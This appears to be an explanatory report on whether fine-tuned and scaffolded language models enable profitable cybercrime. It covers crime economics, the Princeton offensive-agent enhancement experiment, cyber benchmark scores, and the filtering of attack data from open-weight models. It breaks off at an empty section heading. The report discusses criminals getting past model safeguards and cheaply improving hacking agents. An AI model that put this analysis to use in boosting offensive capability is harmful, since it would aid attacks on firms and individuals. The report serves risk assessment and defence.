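# Profitable cybercrime with fine-tuned and scaffolded language models: capability, cost and risk

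## Language models, agents and the business of cybercrime

Cybercrime for profit is crime committed through computers and networks to make money. It includes fraud against individuals and firms, theft of card details and passwords, and extortion of organisations whose files a criminal has locked or copied. The FBI's Internet Crime Complaint Center (IC3) received just over a million complaints from the public in 2025. Reported losses came to $20.877 billion, 26% more than in 2024, according to the FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026).

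Criminals now also have language models, the software behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), an assessment by more than 100 independent experts, estimates that developing a leading model from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars. Almost no criminal group can afford that, but changing an existing model costs far less. Whether such changes are enough to make a model carry out profitable crime depends partly on the software and partly on how criminals earn their money.

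### Models, tokens and access

A language model is a program that has learned statistical patterns from a very large body of text and uses them to continue the text it receives. It processes text as tokens, fragments that average a little less than a word in English. Given a question, the model calculates which tokens are likely to come next, adds one of them, and repeats until the answer is complete. Training adjusts the model's parameters, or weights, which are billions of numbers that store what it has learned.

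Companies that offer models charge by the token, and they charge more for the text a model produces than for the text it takes in. *Claude Fable 5.2*, Anthropic's product page for its strongest public model for technical work, lists $8 per million input tokens and $40 per million output tokens. A job in which the model takes in 200,000 tokens, about as much text as a long novel, and produces 10,000 would cost $2. Reusing text that the service has recently processed and stored costs $0.20 per million tokens.

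The company that runs such a service keeps the model's weights on servers it controls. Customers send text to those servers and receive answers, and the company can refuse a request or close an account. Anyone can download, run and modify the trained parameters of an open-weight model. Its developer cannot recall it after release, and people can use it without being monitored. The best open-weight models are some months behind the best closed ones, so a criminal who wants privacy gives up some capability.

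Safeguards are the training, filters and account monitoring that developers use to stop a model from helping people do harm. For example, when filters on Claude Fable 5.2 flag cybersecurity queries, Anthropic sends many of them to a less capable model. It also keeps data for 30 days by default for safety monitoring, and lets verified security teams apply for looser limits. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* describes safeguards in general as improving but still fallible, and as easier to remove from open-weight models.

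### Fine-tuning, data curation and scaffolding

Fine-tuning means training an existing model further on a smaller, chosen set of examples. A hospital might fine-tune a general model on radiological images to make it better at reading them. The examples can come from a stronger model, which is called distillation. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* mentions researchers who needed only about 1,000 such examples to fine-tune a highly capable model. Data curation means choosing, filtering or removing the examples a model trains on. Developers do this to remove duplicates, to widen the range of subjects and sometimes to keep dangerous knowledge out of the model.

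Scaffolding is software around a model that gives it tools, memory and a procedure to follow, without changing its weights. A language model agent is a language model connected to this software, which carries out the actions specified in the model's output and returns the results to the model.

Suppose a librarian asks an agent how many books in a catalogue file lack a publication year. The scaffolding sends the model the question and a list of tools, including one that opens files and one that runs short programs. The model cannot open the file itself, so it writes a line of text requesting the first rows. The scaffolding opens the file and adds those rows to a running record, which completes one turn. On the next turn, the model receives the whole record, including the column headings, and writes a short program to count the blanks in the year column. If the program fails, the error message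 goes into the record and the model tries something else. If it works, the model gives the librarian the number. Because the whole record goes back to the model at every turn, the low price for stored text greatly reduces the cost of a long job.

An agent that checks a company's network for weaknesses works the same way with different tools, so a model that gets better at long tasks in general tends to get better at hacking too.

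In December 2026, publicly available agents can work for days on loosely defined technical problems. Anthropic reports that Claude Fable 5.2 can direct hundreds of subordinate agents, even more than a thousand. It also reports that the model scores 41.3% on the Remote Labor Index, a test built from paid freelance projects, up from 17.9% for the previous version. Claude Mythos 5.2, available to security teams that apply, scores 76.3% on CyScenarioBench, a cybersecurity test, and 89.6% on a test of rediscovering known software flaws. Its predecessor scored 61.7% and 78.3%. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Carbon come close on several of the general tests, and the Google model leads on one. Cheaper models have also improved. In August, Johnson (2026) reported in *AI’s ‘middle class’ has gotten dramatically better at hacking* that researchers were increasingly worried about them.

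### How the criminal economy works

Phishing was the most common complaint to the FBI in 2025. A phishing message imitates a trusted sender to get a password or a payment. In business email compromise, the criminal poses as a manager or supplier and gets a firm to send money to the wrong account. Investment fraud draws victims into fake trading schemes, often over weeks of friendly conversation. Card thieves use stolen payment details or sell them. Ransomware is malicious software that locks a victim's files until the victim pays, while in data extortion the criminal steals data and demands payment not to publish it. The FBI figures for 2025 show that losses are spread unevenly across types of crime; the last column gives the average loss per complaint.

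| Crime type | Complaints | Reported losses | Loss per complaint |
|---|---|---|---|
| Investment fraud | 72,984 | $8.65 billion | $118,500 |
| Business email compromise | 24,768 | $3.05 billion | $123,000 |
| Credit card and check fraud | 18,774 | $283 million | $15,100 |
| Phishing and spoofing | 191,561 | $216 million | $1,100 |
| Ransomware | 3,611 | $32 million | $9,000 |

The ransomware figure is much too low. The FBI says it normally excludes lost business, wages and repairs, as well as cases that firms take straight to a field office, and that some victims report no amount. Chainalysis, which traces cryptocurrency payments, found about $820 million in payments to ransomware groups in 2025, according to The Record's *Ransomware payments dropped in 2025 as attack numbers reached record levels*. Even that is less than a tenth of the investment fraud losses reported to the FBI. Criminals'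 earnings are also a poor guide to the damage they do. The attack on the carmaker Jaguar Land Rover alone cost the economy more than $2.5 billion, about three times all the ransoms Chainalysis traced that year.

Few cybercriminals handle every stage of an attack themselves. Europol's *The evolving threat landscape* (2026) describes a market in which one group writes ransomware and rents it to affiliates, who carry out the attacks. The group also provides a site for leaking stolen data, help with negotiations and channels for laundering the proceeds. Affiliates can buy access to a company's network from initial access brokers, and stolen passwords from the operators of infostealers, programs that collect them from infected computers. Some groups, such as Cl0p, still handle every stage themselves. Europol counted more than 120 active ransomware brands in 2025 and saw extortion shifting from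 locking files to threatening to publish stolen data, because firms now cope better with losing data than with having it leaked.

Ransomware and access to a victim's network cost little, and most of the money goes to the people who can turn them into a payment, which suggests that such people are scarce. A new version of the LockBit software costs about $500. The Record cites an average price of $439 for access to a network, down from about $1,400 in 2023, although the firm behind the figure adds that much of this cheap access is of limited use. Qilin, a leading ransomware brand, lets the affiliates who carry out the attacks keep 80% to 85% of each ransom.

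Attackers' time has long limited the business of cybercrime. Cormac Herley, a researcher at Microsoft, explained why in *Security, Cybercrime, and Scale* (2014). An attack is worth repeating only if the average gain exceeds the average cost, failures included. In a scalable attack, such as a mass phishing email, doubling the number of targets adds very little to the cost. In a non-scalable attack, the cost rises in proportion to the number of targets, because somebody has to study each one or keep up a conversation with them. Mass attacks have the disadvantage of being visible to everyone, so defenders respond and rivals start running the same attacks.

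Choosing targets also costs money. If one target in 10,000 would yield a profit and the attacker needs one attack in 20 to succeed, the attacker must find a visible sign that is 500 times more common among profitable targets than among the rest. *Where Do All the Attacks Go?* (2011) gives the example of p<!-- -->et names, which sometimes unlock bank accounts, but learning the names of a million strangers' dogs would cost far more than it brought in. Attackers who put effort into each victim therefore look for people with a lot to lose. According to *The Plight of the Targeted Attacker in a World of Scale*, fewer than 2% of people in the United States have above-average wealth, and most of the others face only mass attacks.

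The criminal then has to get paid. Banks can reverse a fraudulent transfer, so a thief with a stolen bank password needs a money mule, who accepts the transfer and sends the money on irreversibly. A mule lasts for one or two transfers, and Herley concluded that the supply of mules limited this trade more than the supply of passwords did. Cryptocurrency has loosened that constraint for extortionists, who now prefer it, but it has done little to reduce the labour of persuading victims. According to the FBI, organised groups in Southeast Asia run most of the big cryptocurrency investment scams, using victims of human trafficking as forced labour. An agent that could do this work well enough for a few dollars a target would make some non-scalable attacks scalable, and people of ordinary means would become worth targeting.

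### Uplift, and three claims about AI and crime

Uplift is how much more an actor can do with the model than with the other means available, and criminals already have many. An affiliate whose agent finds a way into a company saves the $439 that brokers charge on average for such access, which is little compared with the median ransom payment of $59,565 that Chainalysis found for 2025. A newcomer with no contacts in the criminal markets might gain far more from the same agent. An experienced gang might too, if the agent also took over the work that follows the break-in.

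Early warnings about AI and hacking often did not compare the risk with what attackers could already do. *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models* (2024) examines a 2023 paper by Seger and colleagues on the risks of releasing models openly. It finds that the paper gave no evidence that open models had contributed to attacks by helping people make malware, and did not compare the models with what a person could find on the internet or get from a closed model. This criticism is fair, but it concerns models far weaker than today's and does not settle how much AI helps attackers now. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) takes as its baseline a world where attackers get no significant benefit from AI, and counts as marginal risk only what full use of AI would add. Once most criminals use AI, however, nobody can observe that baseline, and researchers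 have to estimate it.

Uplift is also easy to misjudge because people confuse three claims that need different evidence: that a model scores higher on hacking tests, that it breaks into real systems, and that the operation makes money.

A test score measures how a model did on chosen problems under known conditions. Many hacking tests are capture-the-flag exercises, in which solving a puzzle or breaking into a test system reveals a hidden string. The designers usually make sure that a solution exists, and often nobody is defending the system. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* uses the term "evaluation gap" for the general problem that pre-release test results do not reliably predict a model's usefulness or risk in the real world. Tests often overstate a model's ability, though a test with poor scaffolding can also understate what a patient user could do with the model.

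Break-ins leave better evidence, such as server logs and investigators' findings, but this evidence does not show how much the attackers earned. Ransomware groups claimed 50% more attacks in 2025 than in 2024 but took in roughly the same amount of money. Only 28% of victims paid, a record low, and Chainalysis traced $820 million in payments, compared with $813 million in its first count for 2024, The Record reported. Both totals tend to rise as the company identifies more payments.

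Showing that an operation is profitable requires something like the criminals' accounts, with their income from all attempts and their spending on tokens, access, helpers and laundering. Outsiders seldom see these. A profitable operation also need not involve much hacking. Fraud made up 85% of the losses in the FBI figures, and much of it consists of persuading someone to send money, so a model with mediocre scores on hacking tests could still be useful to a fraudster.

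## How much cheap changes improve a model's hacking scores

*AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (Davidson, Denain and colleagues, 2023) examined how much people could improve a model after its training. Most early forecasts of AI progress had concentrated on the computing power (compute) and data developers used to train new models, and on how quickly their algorithms improved. The paper came out in December, when GPT-4 was among the strongest models, so its examples are dated, but its way of measuring improvement is still useful for interpreting the hacking experiments that followed.

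### Measuring improvement in training compute

A post-training enhancement is any technique that improves a model after its main training. Davidson and colleagues sort these techniques into five overlapping kinds. Tool enhancements teach a model to use outside software, such as a calculator or a web browser. Prompting enhancements change the text the model receives, for instance by adding a few solved examples. Scaffolding enhancements organise the model's work into steps and pass information between copies of it. With solution choice, the model produces many answers and some procedure picks one. Data enhancements improve the fine-tuning examples, for example by cleaning them or having a stronger model write them.

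Researchers usually test each technique on the skill it is meant to improve, and a five-point rise on one test may be a bigger achievement than a ten-point rise on another. To make techniques comparable, Davidson and colleagues convert each improvement into a compute-equivalent gain, the factor by which training compute would have to grow to have the same effect. If a model trained with compute C reaches a certain score with the technique, and a model of the same family would need compute C′ to reach that score without it, the gain is C′/C.

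Suppose a model cost $50 million to train, roughly the estimate for GPT-4 that the paper uses, and answers 40% of the questions on a test correctly. Fine-tuning raises its score to 55%. If reaching 55% without fine-tuning would have required $250 million of training, the gain is 250/50, or 5. If fine-tuning cost 1% of the original training, the developer spent $500,000 on a result that would otherwise have required another $200 million.

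Most of the techniques in the survey had a gain above 5, and many were above 20. Fine-tuning typically took less than 1% of the computation used in the original training, and sometimes less than 0.01%. The computation needed to run the model varied far more, from no increase per answer with some techniques to 100 times as much with others. In one experiment, a small model wrote 100 answers to each mathematics problem and a second model chose the best. Together they beat a model that had taken 26 times as much computation to train, but each problem took about 200 times as much computation to answer. A scaffolding program called LATS let GPT-3.5 outscore plain GPT-4 on a programming test, at about 80 times the computation per problem. A criminal would pay for fine-tuning once, but would pay running costs for every target.

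Davidson and colleagues took scores from other researchers' papers instead of running their own experiments, and those researchers had reasons to pick tests that made their methods look good. Many of the models they compared had also been trained inefficiently, which distorts the estimates. When they checked one prompting technique on newer models, the gain was smaller. On one mathematics test, a simple extrapolation produced an estimated gain of 1.2 million, which they considered implausible. Such numbers can arise when extra training barely improves a score, because any other improvement then looks enormous. The measure also fails for many agents, because a bare model cannot open a file or browse the web however long it is trained. They put little confidence in any single estimate but think the estimates are informative taken together.

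None of the tests in the survey's table involved hacking. The survey also had little evidence on how enhancements combine, but suggested that each new one would probably add less than the last.

### The 8 GPU-hour experiment

In May 2025, a group based mainly at Princeton University tested several such changes on hacking tasks. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (Wei, Stroebl and colleagues, 2025) argued that safety tests usually examine an unmodified agent, whereas an attacker would spend time and money improving it. To find out how much a small sum could improve an agent, the group set a budget of eight hours on one H100, an Nvidia data-centre chip, which cost less than $36 at Amazon's rental prices.

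The agent combined Qwen2.5-32B-Coder-Instruct, an open-weight programming model with 32 billion parameters, with scaffolding that researchers at New York University (NYU) had built for capture-the-flag (CTF) exercises. It could not get help from people, stronger models or outside information. It could learn only from its own attempts and whether each had produced the correct flag, the hidden string that proves a task has been solved.

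The tasks came from three benchmarks. InterCode CTF has 100 tasks from picoCTF, a competition for high-school students. Wei and colleagues dropped ten that the agent could not have solved, mostly because their servers no longer existed, and divided the rest into 54 development tasks and 36 test tasks. NYU CTF has 200 tasks from the university's annual competition, and Cybench has 40 from four other competitions. The unmodified agent, allowed 20 turns per attempt, had an average success rate of 0.58 on the InterCode test tasks. It did much worse on the other two benchmarks, solving an average of 2.6 of the 40 Cybench tasks and 6.5 of the 200 NYU CTF tasks, as calculated from the paper's failure counts.

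Wei and colleagues tried five changes. The simplest was to let the agent start from scratch after a failure. The average number of unsolved InterCode tasks fell from 15.1 to 7.0 after ten attempts.

Giving the agent more turns within each attempt raised its InterCode score until about 40 turns. On Cybench, going from 10 turns to 30 let it solve half a task more on average. The agent often got stuck, and in one example it repeated the same output for dozens of turns.

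For the third change, the model read the record of its latest failure and revised its initial instructions before trying again. Unsolved tasks fell from 16.2 to 6.7 over ten attempts. The agent also almost stopped making requests in formats the scaffolding could not interpret.

The fourth was fine-tuning. The agent worked through the development tasks once, and Wei and colleagues fine-tuned the model on the 33 successful runs. They report that the resulting model consistently beat the original on the test tasks, but in their failure counts the average number of unsolved test tasks rose slightly, from 16.2 to 16.8. A model trained for longer left 16.6 unsolved. The longer training also doubled the number of tasks on which the agent stuck to one approach until it ran out of turns. Since the two results conflict and the differences are small, the experiment is weak evidence that fine-tuning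 on so few examples helps. The procedure used 7.1 of the eight GPU-hours.

The last change was to have the model redesign the agent's workflow, using the development tasks for testing. Each round took about two GPU-hours. An early redesign reduced the number of unsolved tasks from 16.2 to 13.2, mainly by eliminating format errors, but results varied considerably between rounds, and a later version did no better.

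The table gives average results on the 36 InterCode test tasks, calculated from the failure counts. The starting points differ slightly because they come from different sets of runs.

| Change | Attempts per task | Solved before | Solved after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting again after a failure | 10 | 20.9 | 29.0 |
| Revising the instructions after each failure | 10 | 19.8 | 29.3 |
| 30 turns per attempt instead of 20 | 1 | 19.8 | 20.9 |
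| Fine-tuning on 33 successful runs | 1 | 19.8 | 19.2 |
| Redesigning the working procedure | 1 | 19.8 | 22.8 |

Within the budget, the model's score rose by more than 40% relative to the baseline, from 0.58 to a little over 0.81, or about 23 percentage points. Wei and colleagues found that revising the instructions was the most effective use of the money.

### How much of the gain comes from retrying

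The usual way to score repeated attempts is pass@k, the probability that at least one of k attempts at a task succeeds. Researchers run the agent n times on a task, count the c successes, and calculate

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. The fraction is the chance that k runs picked at random from the n are all failures. Averaging the result over all tasks gives the benchmark score.

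If 3 of 12 runs on a task succeed, pass@1 is 1 − 9/12, or 0.25. There are 792 ways to choose five runs from the 12, and 126 of them contain only failures, so pass@5 is 1 − 126/792, or about 0.84. Five independent attempts, each with a 25% chance of success, would give 0.76. The formula gives more because it never picks the same run twice. Pass@10 is 1, because only nine runs failed and any ten must include a success. The score rises with the number of attempts, although the agent is no better.

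Repeated tries also account for nearly all of the headline gain in the Princeton result. With ten tries alone, the agent solved 81% of the test tasks, up from a baseline of 58%, a relative improvement of 39%. Revising the instructions between tries raised the improvement to 40%, a difference of about a third of one task. This comparison may slightly understate the benefit of revising, because those runs happened to start from a worse first attempt.

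Each retry also helped less than the one before. The second attempt solved 3.6 more tasks on average, and the tenth solved 0.3 more. Retrying makes success likely on tasks that the agent occasionally solves, but it doesn't help with tasks that the agent has no chance of solving.

It also depends on knowing when an attempt has worked. Wei and colleagues call this having a strong verifier, and they argue that hacking usually provides one, since an intruder can tell whether a system has granted access or revealed protected data. The benchmark resembles crime fairly well in this respect, because a thief can check that a stolen password works by using it.

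### Targets that can be reset and targets that cannot

Wei and colleagues call a target non-stateful if an attacker can return to the same starting point after a failed attempt, so that the failure has no consequences. For example, someone studying a copy of a program on a private computer can restore the copy and try again without anyone noticing. A login page that locks an account after several wrong passwords is stateful, because each failure affects the next attempt. A company's network may also block the attacker's address or record the intrusion, and its staff may investigate.

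Wei and colleagues assume that the attacker gets only one try at a target that cannot be reset, so the right measure is pass@1. The two changes that gave the biggest improvements can't be used in this case because both rely on starting over. Based on the failure counts, the redesigned procedure raised the success rate from 55% to 63%, a relative gain of 15%. Ten extra turns raised it from 55% to 58%, and fine-tuning made no clear difference. The attacker also has to pay for the redesign and the fine-tuning before the attack, without knowing whether they will help against the real target.

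The assumption of a single try is rather strict. Many systems allow a few failed attempts, and an attacker who learns what software a company runs may practise on a copy. Wei and colleagues have this kind of practice in mind when they have the agent train on development tasks before the test. Practice helps only as far as the copy resembles the original, including its defences.

Criminals who do not care which company they rob can also get around the limit by trying once against each of many companies. An agent that succeeded against one company in 50 would get into about 20 out of 1,000, but the attacker would also have to pay for the roughly 980 failures. Herley's observation about mass attacks applies here too, because so many failures would give defenders many chances to recognise the method and block it. The limit therefore protects a particular victim better than it protects the public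 as a whole.

### From a school competition to crime

These results are weak evidence about profitable crime. The 40% gain comes from the easiest of the three benchmarks, a set of exercises for teenagers. Every task had a solution, the software checked the answer automatically, and no defender was watching. There were only 36 test tasks, so each one is worth nearly three percentage points. The paper's margins of error cover variation between runs on those tasks, but not uncertainty about how the agent would do on others. On Cybench and NYU CTF, where Wei and colleagues tested only retries and extra turns, the same agent solved very few tasks in a single attempt.

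CTF exercises also leave out much of the work in a real break-in. *AgentCyberRange* (Liu, Dai and colleagues, 2026) lists the missing steps: finding a company's exposed services, getting a first foothold, collecting internal information and spreading from machine to machine.

On the other hand, the rules of the experiment held the agent back. Real attackers can search the web, ask an expert or use a stronger model. They can also read write-ups of old competitions, which are richer training material than 33 of a weak model's own successes. Wei and colleagues say that they explored only a small part of the possible changes. Their experiment doesn't estimate criminal capability, but it shows that a patient user can get a much higher score from a model than it gets in one attempt under one set of rules. Much of that improvement may cost only tens of dollars.

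### What newer models score

Qwen2.5 is an old model, and much of this testing is too easy for current ones. In 2023, GPT-4 solved 40 of InterCode's 100 tasks. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) reports that the model was tested on 35 of the 40 Cybench tasks and solved every one in all ten attempts. Claude Opus 4.5, an earlier model, had averaged 89%. In May 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, found that Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 succeeded almost every time on even the longest tasks in its own set of short hacking tasks, which would take a human expert up to 12 hours.

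Scores still depend heavily on the spending limit and the number of tries allowed. *How Do LLM Agents Actually Get the Flag?* (Milner, Shao and colleagues, 2026) tested six recent models, including Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5, with a limit of $3 per attempt. The median model found the flag in 79% of its InterCode runs but only 36% of its Cybench runs. The models and scaffolding differed from Anthropic's, so the spending limit may not explain the whole gap between 36% and Anthropic's 100%. *CT0* (2026) warns that a Cybench score without a stated budget measures the budget as much as the model. Tests also differ in how many tries they allow. *Beyond Success Rate* (2026) averages three separate runs per task, with up to three answers in each, while OpenAI has reported pass@12 on its own CTF tests.

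Milner and colleagues also checked how the agents had found their flags. Depending on the benchmark, only 62% to 87% of the flags came from runs in which the agent had visibly carried out an attack. In other runs, the agent had read an exposed flag, looked up an answer or worked out the flag without demonstrating an attack. Of the 127 flags that first appeared in a model's reasoning, human reviewers judged that the model had recalled nine from memory and worked out 115. Counting only demonstrated attacks lowered each model's score by 17% to 23%. The 33 runs in the Princeton fine-tuning may also include some without a demonstrated attack, since Wei and colleagues selected them for having the right flag.

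Because the older tests leave little room for improvement, developers have moved to harder ones. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes them. In CyberGym, a model must crash a program using the description of one of 1,507 past flaws. In ExploitBench, it must turn flaws in a browser component into working attacks, with partial credit for each of 16 capabilities. In ExploitGym, which covers 898 flaws, it must make the target run code of the attacker's choosing, which the benchmark's creators estimate is possible for only 60% to 70% of the flaws. CyScenarioBench tests whole multi-step operations.

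Recent scores come from Neowin's *OpenAI's new GPT-5.5-Cyber tops Claude Mythos 5 in vulnerability benchmark*, which covers a specialised OpenAI model, and noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, which repeats OpenAI's figures for its newer general model.

| Benchmark | Model | Score | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| CyberGym | GPT-5.5-Cyber | 85.6% | Neowin |
| CyberGym | Claude Mythos 5 | 83.8% | Neowin |
| ExploitBench | GPT-6 Astra | 100% | noze |
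| ExploitBench, June–August 2026 set | GPT-6 Astra | 39% | noze |
| ExploitGym | GPT-6 Astra | 42.4% | noze |
| ExploitGym | Claude Fable 5.1 | 30.4% | noze |
| CyScenarioBench | Claude Mythos 5 | 36.7% | Epoch AI |

The last row is from June, and a newer Claude model has since scored much higher. The score fell from 100% to 39% on the newer ExploitBench set, perhaps because the new flaws are more difficult or because the model had benefited from published material about the old ones. OpenAI measured its highest scores without the safeguards customers encounter, on a version the public cannot use.

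The most useful recent results for judging the risk of crime concern defended targets. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a company that tests models for hacking ability, reports a 100% success rate on simulated network attacks and on finding and exploiting flaws. Models have improved quickly at breaking in, but on challenges that involve evading detection, GPT-6 Astra scored 52%, almost the same as the 51% of its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. It did not successfully attack any fully hardened target. Irregular still concluded that offensive use of the model could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, many of which are not hardened.

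### Whether cheap changes still add as much

No one seems to have repeated the Princeton experiment with a 2026 model. Repeating it on InterCode or Cybench would show little, because such a model nearly always succeeds there at the first attempt and so cannot gain 40%. Harder tasks still leave room for improvement, but how much each kind of change helps on them has shifted.

Letting an agent work for longer now raises its hacking scores more than it used to. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, found that evaluators need large token budgets to see what recent models can do. According to *Recent Frontier Models Scale Successfully with Massive Inference Budgets*, a summary of that work, older models stopped improving early because they lost track of what they had done. Models released after November 2025 kept improving with budgets 10 to 50 times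 larger. Agents solved about 8% of AISI's harder tasks only when the budget rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Runs with the larger budget cost about $10 on average and $60 at most.

The effect is clearer in longer operations. AISI has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones, which an expert would need about 20 hours to take over. No model AISI tested completed the attack with fewer than 30 million tokens. AISI's *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compared seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 and found that performance rose log-linearly with the computation spent on a run, with no sign of a plateau. Each tenfold increase in computation added roughly the same amount of progress.

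Scores in *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026) suggest how much extra time helps on a hard benchmark. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 25 on ExploitGym with two hours per task and 35 with six. This 40% relative gain, which matches the Princeton figure by coincidence, came from the extra time alone.

However, *Improving Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (2026) simulated different token limits for one model on Cybench and found that large increases brought negligible improvement. The model's success rate had barely reached 5% after 150,000 tokens and rose much more slowly after that. These results are compatible with the earlier ones if extra computation multiplies a model's existing ability. A model that cannot keep track of its work gains little from a longer run, as the Qwen agent's repeated commands also suggest.

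Elaborate scaffolding, by contrast, matters less for the best models. *Cochise* (2026) notes reports that leading models do well with very simple scaffolding, while more structure still helps smaller models on tasks involving several machines. *Towards Cybersecurity SuperIntelligence (CSI)* (2026) disagrees in part, arguing that different scaffolding programs lead an agent to approach a target differently and that combining them gives the best results. Both could be right, since a leading model might need little help with any one approach and still benefit from trying several, which would be another way of making more attempts.

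The evidence on fine-tuning is also mixed. *Feyospace-v1* (2026) reports that further training raised a model's coverage of the capabilities in a difficult exploitation test from 12.96% to 19.05%, and that results on CTF tasks depended heavily on the training recipe. Milner and colleagues mention CTF-Dojo, a 2025 project that fine-tuned agents on 486 successful runs and improved their scores by up to 11.6 percentage points. This effect is larger and more convincing than the one Wei and colleagues got from 33 runs, but still modest.

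Neowin reported that OpenAI's specialised model, GPT-5.5-Cyber, scored 39.5% on ExploitGym, against 25.95% for ordinary GPT-5.5, a relative gain of 52%. If OpenAI used the same settings throughout, GPT-5.5-Cyber also beat the next general model, GPT-5.6 Sol, which scored 30.3%. On CyberGym, where both versions of GPT-5.5 were already near the top, the gap was under four points. OpenAI has far more data, staff and computers than a criminal gang, so its result is weak evidence of what $36 of fine-tuning would do.

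A criminal with a small open-weight model therefore still has reason to improve its scaffolding and training data. A criminal who can get past a leading model's safeguards gains more by letting the model keep running, but has to pay for that computing time again for each target.

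## Open-weight models and the attack material in their training data

The Princeton experiment began with an open-weight model of 32 billion parameters. By autumn 2026, anyone could download a model almost 90 times that size, and developers had to decide how much hacking ability to leave in the models they released. In China, Moonshot AI removed attack material from the training data for Kimi K3.1 Pro, while Z.ai gave GLM-5.3 extra training in hacking.

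### What Moonshot's filtering achieved

Moonshot announced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October and published the weights in November. According to *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026), the company removed the attack material from the training data so that the release would not extend what free models can do. It also trained a version with that material included and gave both versions the same test, a comparison that developers rarely publish.

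The test described in *Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) used recently disclosed flaws in real software, such as the Linux kernel, with the software's protections switched on. The model received the program, its source code and a short hint. It had three attempts, and succeeded only if it made the program run code of the attacker's choosing. Moonshot also tested its previous model and a rival open model, DeepSeek's V4.1-Flash.

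| Model | Tasks solved | Tasks failed |
|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 33.3% | 66.7% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, trained without the cuts | 90.5% | 9.5% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% | 19.0% |
| DeepSeek V4.1-Flash | 85.7% | 14.3% |

Filtering lowered the model's score by 9.5 percentage points. The unfiltered version improved on Kimi K3 by 57.2 points and the released version by 47.7, so about five-sixths of the improvement remained. The effect looks bigger in the last column, where filtering doubled the failures. Since the unfiltered model was already near the top of the scale, the same filtering might lower the score more on harder flaws.

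Moonshot had noticed that the model's hacking ability rose steadily with more training. Maier reports that the company traced the rise to security content mixed into general training data and to security tasks used in reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever earned a good result. Maier concludes that nobody had trained the model to hack on purpose. That reading is generous, since security tasks give a model practice at hacking, but Moonshot did remove both sources and keep the general coding tasks.

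The most likely reason so much ability survived is that ordinary programming teaches a lot of it. To fix a bug in unfamiliar code, a programmer has to work out how the program behaves on unexpected input, and an attacker looking for a flaw does much the same. The filter may also have missed some material, and it was applied late. Moonshot appears to have built K3.1 Pro on the same base as K3, so the new model would have kept whatever K3 had learned about security in its original training. Further training on code could have made that knowledge more useful. Moonshot gave no details of its training data, and comparing one pair of models on an in-house test cannot distinguish between these explanations.

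The filtering served Moonshot's stated purpose. By Moonshot's own figures, the unfiltered model would have been the best open model on this test, while the released one scores below DeepSeek's. But the filtering took little away from criminals, because they could already download DeepSeek's model, which is better at these tasks.

The filtering also did not keep Kimi K3.1 Pro far from the frontier. In December, AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) compared the two models on three new simulated networks with stronger defences than AISI's earlier ones. The filtered Kimi did about as well as Anthropic's model from June, making it the first open-weight model to reach that level. Neither model completed AISI's hardest network.

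### Training on competition write-ups

Other researchers have added attack material to see how much it helps. Cyber-Zero (2025) fine-tuned an open-weight model with 32 billion parameters on records derived from write-ups, which competitors publish to explain how they solved a capture-the-flag task. The model's scores rose by up to 13.1 percentage points across InterCode, NYU CTF and Cybench, the three benchmarks from the Princeton experiment. The Princeton group's fine-tuning on 33 of its agent's successful runs had made no clear difference.

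It is hard to tell whether the model became a better hacker or only a better competitor. Write-ups explain general techniques, but they also show what a flag looks like and which tricks organisers favour. If a benchmark reuses old competition tasks, a write-up may contain the answer, unless the researchers remove it. *A Survey of LLM-Driven Penetration Testing* (He, Dong and colleagues, 2026) reviewed 81 papers on agents that test systems by attacking them. It concluded that pass-or-fail scores cannot distinguish real ability from adaptation to a benchmark, and that CTF-style tests tend to overestimate what an agent could do in the real world.

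CTFusion, a 2026 benchmark, detected 71 cases of memorisation, and removing them lowered success by 29%. Milner and colleagues found very little memorisation, so it seems to vary a lot between tests. In another project, a model with 7 billion parameters matched one ten times its size after training on 300 write-ups. Narrow training can evidently make up for a model's smaller size on narrow tests. On PACEbench, a 2025 benchmark, however, every agent scored zero against targets behind a web application firewall, which blocks suspicious requests to a website. Newer models may do better, but a firewall of this kind is an ordinary defence.

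Some familiarity would still help a criminal. An agent that sends its scaffolding fewer unreadable requests is more reliable in any setting, but knowing the usual form of a flag doesn't help inside a company's network. New tasks, written after the training and unlike anything in it, would separate familiarity that helps in real attacks from familiarity that helps only on the benchmark better than another run on InterCode would.

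The same doubt applies to Moonshot's figures. Removing security tasks removes practice with their format as well as knowledge of attacks, so part of the 9.5-point loss may come from unfamiliarity with the format. A user could probably restore that familiarity more easily than the missing knowledge.

For a criminal, though, the more important comparison is between fine-tuning an old model and waiting for a new one. Moonshot released Kimi K3 in mid-July and announced its successor 14 weeks later, with a score 47.7 points higher. Cyber-Zero measured its gain from fine-tuning on different tests, so the two numbers are not directly comparable, but the criminal pays nothing for Moonshot's improvement.

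Z.ai did the specialised training itself. Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026) reports that Z.ai had GLM-5.3 practise cybersecurity tasks in controlled environments to make it better at finding flaws. The model scored 84.5% on CyberGym, above Anthropic's Fable 5. noze's *GLM-5.3* (2026) reports that the model uses the same base model as GLM-5.2 and that Z.ai attributes every gain to further training. A gang that downloads GLM-5.3 gets the benefit of training it could not have done itself.

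### Whether filtering survives later modification

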